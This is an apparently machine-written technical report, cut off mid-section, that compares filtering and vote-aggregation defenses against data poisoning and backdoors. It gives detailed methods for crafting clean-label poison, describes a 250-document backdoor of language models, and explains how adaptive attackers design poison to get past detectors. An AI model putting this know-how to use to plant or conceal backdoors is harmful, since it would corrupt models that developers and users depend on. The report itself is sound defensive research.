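# Filtering training data or aggregating models: two defenses against poisoning and backdoors

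## Poisoning, backdoors and the two kinds of defense

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine learning model learns. A model that sorts photographs of road signs learns from labeled images, and a language model learns from documents. Someone who can add or alter these samples can change how the model behaves. This makes poisoning a training-time attack, unlike evasion, in which the attacker tampers only with the inputs to a finished model.

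Attackers can poison training data because of how developers gather it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that outsiders can put corrupted material on the web for a scraper to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users. For example, an attacker can target the email filter SpamBayes by sending spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns those words as signs of spam and then gives legitimate mail a high spam score.

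Defenders can filter the training data by scoring samples and removing the suspicious ones, or they can keep all the data and train in a way that stops a few bad samples from deciding the result. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) sorts the literature loosely along this line. Many papers call filtering data sanitization. The main alternative in this report is vote aggregation, in which the defender trains several models on different parts of the data and returns the answer that most of them give. Other defenses include inspecting a finished model for hidden behavior and screening the inputs that users send it.

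### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, uses a road-sign classifier to distinguish the main attacks. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy by adding poisoned samples that shift the boundary between classes until the model generally mistakes stop signs for speed-limit signs. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies this as availability poisoning because it makes the system useless to its legitimate users. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few specific stop signs that the attacker chose beforehand, while leaving almost all its other predictions unchanged.

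A backdoor is a behavior planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker might paste a small square onto some training images and label them all "speed limit". The model learns to connect the square with the label, so it classifies a stop sign with the square on it as a speed limit sign. The trigger can also be a faint pattern spread over the whole image, an ordinary object such as a pair of sunglasses in a face-recognition system, or a phrase in a language model. Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor requires the attacker to alter the input at test time as well as the training data, but it works on any input that carries the trigger.

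An owner who measures accuracy on clean test data will probably notice an indiscriminate attack but miss the others. Researchers therefore separately report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Cinà and colleagues say it is still an open question how much damage indiscriminate attacks can do to modern neural networks, because the attacks that worked on deep networks while keeping labels correct required altering a large fraction of the training set.

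Attackers can also use poisoning to extract information. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite work in which poisoned data made it easier to tell whether a given record was in the training set.

### Wrong labels and right ones

The simplest poisoned sample is an unaltered image with a wrong label. A person who checks every label will catch it. A clean-label attack evades this check because its poisoned samples have labels that look correct to a human.

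One way to build such samples is feature collision. A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies the features. Let *f* be the part that computes them. The attacker picks a target image *t* that the model should get wrong, takes a harmless image *b* from the class into which *t* should fall, and searches for a new image *x* that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

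The term with *f* pulls *x* toward the target in the network's feature space. The other term keeps *x* close to *b* pixel by pixel, and β sets the balance between the two. A human sees *x* as an ordinary member of *b*'s class and labels it that way. A model trained on that label then assigns the region around the target's features, including the target itself, to *b*'s class.

This works best when the victim fine-tunes a ready-made model and leaves *f* fixed. If the victim trains from scratch, *f* changes during training and the collision may disappear. Goldblum and colleagues describe a later method, Witches' Brew, that avoids this problem. The attacker crafts poison that pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training directly on the attacker's goal would. This method achieved the first targeted poisoning of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection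 of over a million photographs.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows, and a claim that a defense works means little without one. The attacker may be able to insert samples, delete them, or alter their content or labels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, allow any insertions and deletions up to a fixed number, with no limit on what the inserted samples contain. They treat an altered sample as a deletion plus an insertion, so it counts as two changes toward that number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, let the attacker rewrite a fixed number of a language model's training examples at will. To keep the attack covert, the model must behave normally whenever the trigger is absent.

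An attacker may know the training data, the model and the training procedure, or the exact inputs the model will later receive. An attacker with full knowledge is rare in practice but useful for testing a defense against the worst case. One with partial knowledge can train a substitute model on similar data, craft the poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the real model. Some published attacks assume knowledge that a real attacker would seldom have. Cinà and colleagues object that several targeted attacks optimize the poison for one test image and measure success on that same image, although a camera on the road would never take the identical picture twice. The attacker may also know which defense is in use, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive.

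To filter, the defender needs access to the training data and, for some filters, a second, trustworthy dataset for comparison. Voting among models requires control over training. Neither defense offers much protection if the owner outsources all of the training to a company that is itself the attacker, since the company can train on whatever it likes.

### Count and percentage

Papers report the size of an attack as the number of poisoned samples or as their share of the training set. Ten samples are 1% of a thousand and 0.001% of a million, so an attacker must poison more samples to reach a fixed percentage as datasets grow. If success depended on the percentage, the largest models would be the safest.

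Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well at every size, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

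The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same training batch, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of successive learning steps on poisoned data.

For some attacks, the number of poisoned samples is not the only thing that matters. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) cites an earlier finding that, at a fixed percentage of poisoned data, some attacks grow stronger on larger datasets while others grow weaker. The attacks that weakened did so even though the larger datasets held more poisoned samples, so the count alone cannot explain their strength. The kind of poison also matters a great deal. In Wang and Feizi's tests on 1.28 million small images, adding a black square of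 16 by 16 pixels to 32 of them gave an attack success rate of 70% against a single undefended model. When the trigger was one black pixel, 384 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 0.5%, and it took 1,281 to reach 67%.

A defender should know both the percentage and the number of poisoned samples, because they affect different parts of the problem. When the percentage is low, a filter can discard many more clean samples than poisoned ones. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean samples in Wang and Feizi's dataset, it would discard about 12,800 good images to catch at most 32 poisoned ones. For a vote among models, the count matters more because it limits how many models the poison can reach.

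### One dataset, both defenses

Take 1,000 labeled images of road signs, 10 of which an attacker has inserted.

The filter gives every image a score and removes those that score above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images that it removes. If these rates are 80% and 10%, the filter removes 8 of the 10 poisoned images and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so most of the images it removes are clean. The defender then trains one model on the remaining 893 images, 2 of which are poisoned.

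Whether the attack survives depends on what 2 poisoned images can do and on which 2 they are. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that, in the attacks it examined, about 8% of the poisoned samples were responsible for the attack's success when a model was trained from scratch, and around 90% were when a pretrained model learned a new task. A filter with a mediocre true positive rate can therefore happen to catch the few samples that matter while one with a high rate misses them.

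For the vote, the defender keeps every image and uses a fixed rule to assign each one to exactly one of 50 partitions of about 20 images. The defender then trains one base model on each partition. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the rule is a hash function that computes the partition from the sample's content. The 10 poisoned images fall into at most 10 partitions, so at least 40 base models are the same as they would have been without the attack.

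Suppose that without the attack, 40 of the 50 models would label a stop sign "stop" and 10 would label it "speed limit". In the worst case, the attacker changes 10 of the 40 "stop" votes, the tally becomes 30 to 20, and the answer is still "stop". If the tally had started at 33 to 17, the same attack would have made it 23 to 27 and changed the answer. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so a lead of more than 20 votes is safe against 10 inserted images. This arithmetic is the basis of the certificate, a proven number of inserted or removed training samples that cannot change a given prediction.

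If the attacker alters 10 existing images instead of adding 10 new ones, the originals disappear from up to 10 partitions and the altered versions can land in 10 others, so as many as 20 models may differ from their clean versions. The 40 to 10 vote could then become 20 to 30.

In the toy example, partitioning can also reduce the number of poisoned images a model trains on while raising their percentage. A partition with one poisoned image among 20 is 5% poison, five times the share in the full dataset, but its model trains on one poisoned image where an undefended model would train on ten. The drawback is that each base model learns from only 20 images, which is very little for any real task.

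### What has to be true for each to work

A filter can catch poisoned samples only if they look different from clean ones. Cinà and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting that they will, which is that poisoned samples must differ from the rest to affect training. But a sample can differ enough to affect training and still differ only in the way that unusual clean samples do. For example, sunglasses would predict an employee's name in a face dataset where that employee always wears them, and also in one where an attacker has added sunglasses to various faces and labeled those faces with the employee's name.

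In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue formally that without some assumption about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature, and no general method can detect it. Filtering can still work under such an assumption. Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and has theoretical guarantees when that holds. Every filter therefore depends on an assumption, often unstated, about how poisoned data differs from clean data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

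Voting does not depend on what the poison looks like. It works if the poison reaches too few models to alter the result, or reaches enough of them but changes too few of their answers. The first can be proved from the vote tally, but the second has to be tested by experiment. Wang and Feizi note that it may take several poisoned samples to change the answer of even one base model. They also say that voting helps beyond its proven limit when attack success falls as the training set shrinks and the percentage of poison stays the same, which they call poisoning overfitting. Splitting the data produces these smaller sets, with the same percentage of poison on average.

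If the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues were spread across the training data of 50 language models that vote, they could reach every model, so the vote tally would guarantee nothing. But each model would receive only about 5 of them, and in their experiments even 100 failed to plant the backdoor. The vote might still resist the attack if the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the data, also determines success at that scale. This is an extrapolation, and testing it would be expensive because it requires training 50 language models from scratch.

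Voting can fail for reasons unrelated to the number of poisoned samples. The clean models must agree by a good margin, and they must agree on the right answer, since voting also preserves their shared mistakes. Defending against backdoors also requires that the trigger not mislead a model that never saw it in training. A patch that covers the word on a stop sign could mislead all 50 models even if no training data were poisoned.

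### The other meaning of "aggregation"

In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, which averages them into one shared model. Researchers also call this aggregation, but it differs from voting, which keeps the models separate and counts their answers. Because averaging merges the updates, a malicious one can affect the model that everybody uses. The attacker is also stronger in one respect, since a participant controls the update itself as well as the data behind it. Defenders use robust averaging, which limits the effect of extreme updates.

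## Scoring training samples and removing the suspicious ones

The filter in the road-sign example began with a score for every image. To compute these scores, the defender needs a representation of each sample, a list of numbers that stands for it.

Raw pixels are the simplest representation, but they rarely work well for photographs. A small trigger changes only a few pixels, while two clean pictures of the same stop sign can differ in almost all of them. Many filters for image data therefore use a neural network's features. The defender usually gets these by training a preliminary model on the suspect data, hoping that the model's features will differ between poisoned and clean samples once it has learned the backdoor. Because this model contains the backdoor, the defender must discard it and train the final model from scratch.

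### Distance from the class average

One natural score is a sample's distance from the average of its class. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) analyzed two filters of this kind for problems with two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Let *x* be the numbers that represent a sample, *y* its label, μ(y) the centroid (average) of the samples with that label, and μ(−y) the centroid of the other class. The defender trains only on samples in the feasible set *F*, which contains every pair (x, y) that the filter accepts.

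The sphere rule accepts a sample that lies within a radius r(y) of its class centroid:

F_sphere = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r(y)}

The slab rule looks only at position along the line that joins the two centroids, with a limit s(y):

F_slab = {(x, y) : |⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s(y)}

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

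Suppose the "stop" class has its centroid at (0, 0) and the "speed limit" class at (10, 0). Two samples labeled "stop", at (0, 6) and (6, 0), are both 6 away from their centroid, so the sphere rule gives them the same score. Their slab values are 0 and 60, because only the sample at (6, 0) is displaced toward the other class. A defender can keep only the samples that pass both rules.

A filter is fixed if the attacker's samples cannot change the feasible set. For example, a text filter might accept only documents whose words are all on an approved list. Steinhardt and colleagues also tested an idealized fixed filter that uses the true centroids of the clean data. Real defenders don't know these centroids, but if an attack succeeds against this filter, a practical version is unlikely to do better.

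Steinhardt and colleagues trained linear classifiers and let the attacker add up to 30% as many poisoned samples as there were clean ones. With the idealized filter, test error never rose above 4% on telling handwritten 1s from 7s or dogs from fish. On film reviews, however, adding only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that these extra dimensions enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart, which gives the attacker more poisoned samples to choose from.

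To find these attacks, they repeatedly added the accepted sample on which the current model did worst and then updated the model. For a fixed filter, the same procedure also gives an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack. This limit was 7% error for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. It relies on a convex loss, a property of simple classifiers that neural networks lack.

### When the poison moves the filter

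In practice, a defender has to estimate the centroids from the suspect data, including the poisoned points. The filter then depends on those points, so the attacker can use them to move the feasible set.

In a simple example, 100 clean samples lie on a line with their centroid at 0, and a filter accepts anything within 3 of the centroid it computes. If an attacker adds 30 samples at 3.9, the centroid moves to 0.9. The poisoned samples are then 3 away from it, so the filter accepts them. If the attacker added only 5 samples, the filter would accept them no further out than 3.15.

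The slab rule is easier to manipulate. When the attacker moves one centroid, the line between the centroids turns, and the accepted region turns with it. Steinhardt and colleagues found an attack that turned the region far enough to admit a single point where nearly all the poison was placed. With 30% poison, the error on the digits rose to 40%, ten times the worst result against the idealized filter. The error on dogs and fish rose to 22%. The digits remained safe at 5% poison or less. A data-dependent filter also complicates certificates, since one inserted sample can change which other samples the defender removes.

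Most filters that defenders use on neural networks are data-dependent, often in two ways, because the poison affects both the filter's statistics and the model that computes the features.

### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, looks for the direction in which a class's features vary most. The defender trains a preliminary model and then does the following for each class:

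1. Compute the features f(x) of every sample with that label.
2. Center the features by subtracting their average, f̄, from each.
3. Find the top singular direction *v* of the centered features, which is the direction of length 1 along which they spread out most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction, ⟨f(x) − f̄, v⟩².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores.

This works if the poison is the largest source of variance in the features. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned and the average features of poisoned and clean samples differ by a vector Δ. This difference adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If clean features vary little along Δ, the added variance must exceed their largest variance in any direction. Otherwise *v* will align with some natural difference, such as light versus dark backgrounds, and the filter will remove unusual clean images.

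For a class with 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned samples, ε is 4.8% and ε(1 − ε) is about 0.045, so the two averages must be at least 4.7 standard deviations apart, using the standard deviation of the clean samples in the direction where they vary most. With only 25 poisoned samples, the averages must be at least 14 standard deviations apart. If there are few enough poisoned samples, the method will miss them even if their features are distinctive.

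SPECTRE, from 2021, reduces this problem by rescaling the features before it looks for outliers. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean features and replaces each f(x) with

Σ^(−1/2) (f(x) − μ)

Whitening rescales the features so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. This can make a modest shift caused by poisoning stand out if it lies in a direction where clean samples originally varied little. SPECTRE then ranks the samples by a score that can combine several directions, and the defender removes the highest-scoring ones.

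The covariance estimate has to be robust, meaning that a minority of unusual samples cannot change it much. An ordinary covariance computed from all the samples would include the variance that the poison adds along Δ. Whitening with it would give the data the same variance in every direction, including Δ, so there would be no top direction to find.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, called activations, to split each class into two groups of similar samples, and treats the smaller group as poisoned. The idea is that a model recognizes clean stop signs by their shape and lettering but recognizes poisoned images with the same label by the trigger, so their activations differ.

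The method also splits a clean class in two, so the defender needs a further check before removing anything, such as whether the groups are far apart or very unequal in size. Rare poison is also hard to isolate, because common clustering methods tend to find groups of similar size. If a class has 5,000 clean images and 20 poisoned ones, the method may separate two kinds of clean image and leave the poisoned ones inside one of those groups.

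### Comparing samples with a verified set

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering infer what poison looks like from the suspect data alone. Other filters start from samples that someone has checked. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGE* that these filters usually assume access to 100 to 10,000 samples known to be clean, and that this assumption is risky. They cite a study in which five such defenses failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

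SAGE uses a much smaller verified set that includes a few confirmed poisoned samples. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the set has 22 images, with two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. The defender might get the poisoned images from a forensic investigation after an attack.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE trains its feature extractor on a different collection, CIFAR-100. In each training step, the extractor receives some images with known labels and has to predict the labels of others from their similarity to these. This teaches it to place similar images close together. The defender then freezes the extractor and gives each suspect image *x* the score

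p(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) · g(j) / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Both sums run over the verified images *j*. The label g(j) is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim is the cosine similarity of two images' features, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The score is the weighted share of verified images that are poisoned, and the defender removes *x* if the score is 0.5 or more.

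An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09. For a score of 0.5, the two poisoned images must together get as much weight as the twenty clean ones, so each must count about ten times as much as a typical clean image. If τ is 13, the image's cosine similarity to the poisoned images must be about 0.18 higher than to the clean ones. The cutoff therefore tends to keep an image unless it is clearly closer to the known poison than to the clean images.

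Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three targeted clean-label attacks, each with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. SAGE removed at least 480 of the poisoned images on average, along with several hundred clean ones. In total it removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and attack success fell to between 0% and 5%.

SAGE did less well on four clean-label backdoors that poisoned 1% of the training set. Against Narcissus, which optimizes a trigger to push images strongly toward the target class, it cut attack success from 91% to 13%. The other three attacks carefully selected which images of the target class to poison, and they still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time. Activation clustering had almost no effect on these three, and SPECTRE had almost none on one of them.

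The choice of verified images matters more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues drew the clean ones evenly from all classes, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew them at random. They did not test the effect of mistakenly including a poisoned image in the verified clean set. The extractor may also work poorly on images unlike those it was trained on, such as medical scans, and filters for language-model data need different features.

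### How the filters compare on CIFAR-10

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison, testing 13 filters against ten backdoor attacks. They used a balanced version of CIFAR-10, with the same number of images in every class, and ensured that each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time before filtering. They do not state the poisoning rate for this comparison, although several of their other experiments use 0.3%.

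One of the 13 is their own method, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP). It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the preliminary model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger the model has learned well tends to keep working despite the noise, so predictions should change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. RPP takes the largest change in any class's probability, averages it over three noisy copies, and removes the images with the lowest averages.

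The table shows the share of poisoned images that three of the filters removed, then the share of clean images they removed. BadNets adds a patch and changes the label, Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
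| Blend | 91.8% / 4.9% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 98.8% / 6.1% |
| WaNet | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61.3% / 5.1% | 45.6% / 17.9% | 95.0% / 16.2% |
| Narcissus | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering work well on BadNets and Blend but fail on Narcissus. Spectral signatures remove 12.1% of the Narcissus poison and 8.5% of the clean images, which is little better than choosing at random. Activation clustering does worse than random because it removes a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones.

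A likely reason is that Narcissus images are correctly labeled. In the BadNets attack, a picture of a truck might be labeled "airplane", so its features differ from those of real airplanes in several ways. A Narcissus image labeled "airplane" shows an airplane, and the trigger makes the model more confident of that, so there may be no separate group of features to find.

RPP's results are better, but they come from its own developers, who ran the other methods with their recommended settings. RPP also removed nearly a fifth of the clean images in the Narcissus test.

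Results can differ sharply between papers. In Han and colleagues' tests, activation clustering reduced the success rate of the Narcissus attack to 4%, the lowest of any filter they tried. In the RPP comparison, it found only 9.3% of the poison. The two papers used different training procedures, and the first measured attack success while the second measured detection. A published detection rate may not hold on other data.

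Some of these defenses also remove less poison when one class is much larger than the others. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with one class twice as large as each of the other nine, and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. Spectral signatures then removed 55.6% of the BadNets poison, down from 93.1%. When the large class was 200 times the size of the others, spectral signatures removed 0.1% and activation clustering removed none. RPP still removed 83.3%, perhaps because it scores each image by its own behavior rather than by comparing it with the rest of its class.

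### 250 poisoned images in 50,000

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 of 50,000 images (0.5%) with a BadNets patch. Suppose also that the defender uses spectral signatures and that the rates from the RPP comparison apply here.

The filter removes 93.1% of the 250 poisoned images (about 233) and 5.6% of the 49,750 clean ones (2,786), so about 92% of the removed images are clean. The defender trains on the remaining 46,981 images, of which 17 are poisoned. This lowers the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.036%.

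With the Narcissus rates, the filter would remove about 30 poisoned images and 4,229 clean ones. The remaining 220 poisoned images would make up 0.48% of the data, so the poisoning rate would hardly change.

In the BadNets case, only the 17 remaining poisoned images can affect the new model. They aren't a random sample of the poison, because they had the lowest scores and so look most like clean data along the direction the filter uses. The earlier study of effective poisons found that about 8% of the poison causes most of the effect in models trained from scratch. If that holds here, it would be 20 of the original 250 images, and the 17 that remain could include most of those 20 or none.

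Some backdoor attacks need fewer than 20 poisoned images. Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor with 18 poisoned images of handwritten digits, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time. However, their dataset was extremely unbalanced and had only about 6,000 images, so the poisoning rate was 0.3%. The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the trigger. In Wang and Feizi's tests, a large black square needed far fewer than a single black pixel.

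Other attacks need more of their poisoned samples to remain after filtering. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 images, SAGE removed only about half of the 250 poisoned images, yet the success rate of a targeted attack fell from 30% to 10%.

Han and colleagues' results for Witches' Brew are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN, one of the filters they compared, flags an image if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbors in feature space. It removed only 19 of 500 poisoned images on average, but attack success fell from 75% to 10%. Perhaps the attack depended mainly on those 19 images. But the model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, and removing about 205 of 50,000 images shouldn't lower accuracy that much. The models trained after filtering may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way that also weakened the attack. The same doubt applies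 to SAGE's result against Witches' Brew, where accuracy fell by a similar amount.

A defender can test a filter more directly by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the data, running the filter, retraining, and measuring how often the backdoor still works. This tests the whole procedure instead of only the detection rate, but the result applies only to the kind of attack planted.

### Setting the threshold when the poisoning rate is unknown

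The usual rule for spectral signatures is to remove 1.5 times as many samples as the defender expects to be poisoned. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker has targeted, so the rule applies to every class. If the defender correctly expects 250 poisoned images in a ten-class dataset, the filter removes 375 from each class, or 3,750 in total. Even with a perfect ranking, 3,500 of the removed images would be clean.

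A wrong guess about the number of poisoned images makes this worse. If the defender expects 250 but there are 1,000 in one class, at least 625 of them will remain. If the defender expects 1,000 and there are only 250, the filter will remove 15,000 images, 30% of the dataset.

Instead of guessing, the defender can choose how much clean data they are willing to lose. RPP scores 100 images known to be clean and sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. If the clean training images score like these 100, the filter should wrongly remove at most about 6% of them. This limit does not depend on the poisoning rate, but it does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of the poison.

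In practice the loss can be larger. Lin and colleagues found rates of 4% to 5.5% when they tested the limit on held-out clean images, but up to 19.6% in the comparison of attacks. This is possibly because the preliminary model has already seen the training images, so its predictions on them may be unusually stable, which would lead RPP to flag them as poisoned. A defender can check whether clean images were removed by inspecting a random sample of the removed images, at least when the attack involves visibly wrong labels.

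Another option is to sharpen the difference between poisoned and clean samples until the threshold matters less. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, do this with a filter called HARVEY, which needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the poisoning rate. It relies on the observation that models usually learn a backdoor more easily than they learn ordinary images. Its score is

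loss = C · (1 − p)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label and *C* is a constant. A low loss means that the model has learned the sample easily.

HARVEY first trains a model on all the data and selects the half with the lowest loss. It trains a new model on this half while making it unlearn the other half, and uses the new model's losses to choose a smaller, more heavily poisoned subset. After several rounds, the model has learned the backdoor much better than the real task. HARVEY then treats samples with a loss below C/2, to which the model gives a probability above one half, as poisoned. Many clean images of the target class are among them, so HARVEY uses the model from the first round to recover these images before the final training.

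Zhao and Wressnegger report that attack success fell below 2% even in the worst case, with little loss of accuracy. Most of their main tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, which makes the first step much easier. If all the poison falls in the low-loss half, that half is 20% poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, that half would be only 1% poisoned, and the next model would still learn mostly from clean images.

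A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can reasonably run the filter at several thresholds and retrain the model at each. Accuracy on clean data shows how much can be removed before the model gets too much worse. By planting backdoors of their own, the defender can also measure how much removal it takes to stop known attacks. These tests don't cover an attacker who knows the filter and designs every poisoned sample to score just inside the threshold.

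## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

Published detection rates, such as those in the RPP comparison, mostly measure how well a filter catches attacks that existed when its developers built it. The developers can adjust the filter to catch those attacks, but an attacker can then study the finished filter and change the poison until it gets through.

Suppose a filter removes the 5% of each class that lies furthest from the class average. If the poison in a test lies far from the average, the filter may catch all of it. But an attacker who knows the rule can place every poisoned sample among the other 95%, so the filter catches none of them. Poison that close to the average may do little harm. To find out how much it does, the defender has to build such an attack and train a model on whatever passes the filter.

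### Poison designed to pass five detectors

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested filters for linear classifiers against an attacker who knows the filter. They assumed the attacker also has the clean training data and the test data, and knows how the defender trains. The attacker could add poisoned samples equal to at most 3% of the number of clean ones. The defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained on the rest.

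They tested five detectors. Two were the sphere and slab rules, which measure a sample's distance from its class centroid. The others worked as follows:

- The loss detector trains a model on all the data and removes the samples that the model fits worst.
- The SVD detector finds the main directions in which the data vary and removes samples that lie largely outside them.
- The nearest-neighbor detector removes samples that are far from their fifth-closest neighbor.

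Koh and colleagues ran the five detectors separately and counted an attack as successful only if it raised test error against all of them. The figures below therefore come from whichever detector limited the damage most.

Adding 3% poison to the Enron spam dataset, about 124 emails on top of 4,137, raised test error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, adding about 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 raised it from 12% to 29%. Error rose less on the image datasets, from 1% to 8% for dogs and fish and hardly at all for handwritten 1s and 7s. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open.

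A person reading the poisoned emails might still have noticed them, because the classifier used only word counts, and the attacker's word counts didn't have to correspond to a grammatical sentence or have a believable label.

### Why ordinary points can do damage together

These detectors score one sample at a time, but training combines the influence of all the samples. Suppose each of 124 unusual emails pushes the model by one unit. If the emails are unusual for unrelated reasons, they push in different directions and mostly cancel out, leaving a total push of about 11 units (the square root of 124). If an attacker has chosen them to push the same way, the total is 124 units, even though no single email needs to be more extreme than an unusual clean one.

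Clustering the poison also helps it pass three of the detectors. If an attacker adds six identical emails, each has five neighbors at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbor detector keeps them all, however far they are from the rest of the mail. A large enough cluster can create one of the main directions that the SVD detector finds. It can also pass the loss detector, because a model that fits one email in the cluster fits all of them.

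Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, an attacker can concentrate the poisoned samples at a few points without losing influence over the model. If the region of accepted samples is fixed and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), an attacker who can produce a model with some number of poisoned samples can produce the same model with no more samples, placed at just two points, one per class. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

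Clustering does not help the attacker get past the sphere and slab rules, because 3% poison barely moves the class centroids. The attacker instead keeps the poison within the rules' limits. The earlier attack, which used 30% poison, worked by turning the slab itself.

A more accurate detector might not be enough either. Koh and colleagues point out that for many kinds of data, an attacker could substantially shift the data's averages even if the defender had a perfect model of clean samples. Each poisoned sample can be plausible even if the collection as a whole is unusual.

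These results are from 2018 and concern linear models, for which training reliably finds the best fit. Koh and colleagues say that poison designed for a neural network might fail when training starts from a different random seed. The newer filters in this report were tested mainly on backdoors and targeted attacks against neural networks. It is unknown whether they would stop the Enron and IMDB attacks.

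### An outlier test on clean-label images

Some poison passes a filter even though the attacker did not optimize it to do so. Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack that succeeded against ImageNet models trained from scratch, is an example.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) ran an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 poisoned images, all in one class of 5,000. When the filter removed 10% of that class, it caught 248 poisoned images on average over six runs, compared with 200 expected from removing images at random. When it removed 20%, it caught 467, compared with 400 at random.

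The 10% filter left about 1,750 poisoned images in the data. In another CIFAR-10 experiment by Geiping and colleagues, 500 were enough for the attack to succeed 90% of the time. On ImageNet, they randomly discarded half of the training data, clean and poisoned alike, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they discarded 70%, it succeeded in 60% of runs.

In later tests by Han and colleagues (2026), SAGE removed nearly all of the Witches' Brew images. Unlike the outlier filter, SAGE had confirmed poisoned images to compare against. The 2020 result still shows that looking for outliers in a network's features can fail almost completely, but it no longer supports the broader claim that filters cannot find this poison.

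### Attacks that hide the gap between features

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all need some gap between the features of poisoned and clean samples. Attackers have tried to close this gap, for example by adding cover samples, which are training images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with other features of the image to predict the attacker's label, which tends to make the features of poisoned and clean images more alike.

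Adap-Blend (Qi and colleagues, 2023) combines cover samples with a trigger that differs between training and use. If it closes the gap, filters that depend on the gap should fail. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine detectors, including their own, on twelve backdoor attacks, one of which was Adap-Blend.

For five of the detectors, the table gives the share of Adap-Blend's poisoned images removed, followed by the share of clean images removed. PSBD randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how its predictions shift. Confusion Training deliberately mislabels some clean images during training, so that the model struggles to learn anything except the backdoor. AGPD uses the gradients of a network's activations.

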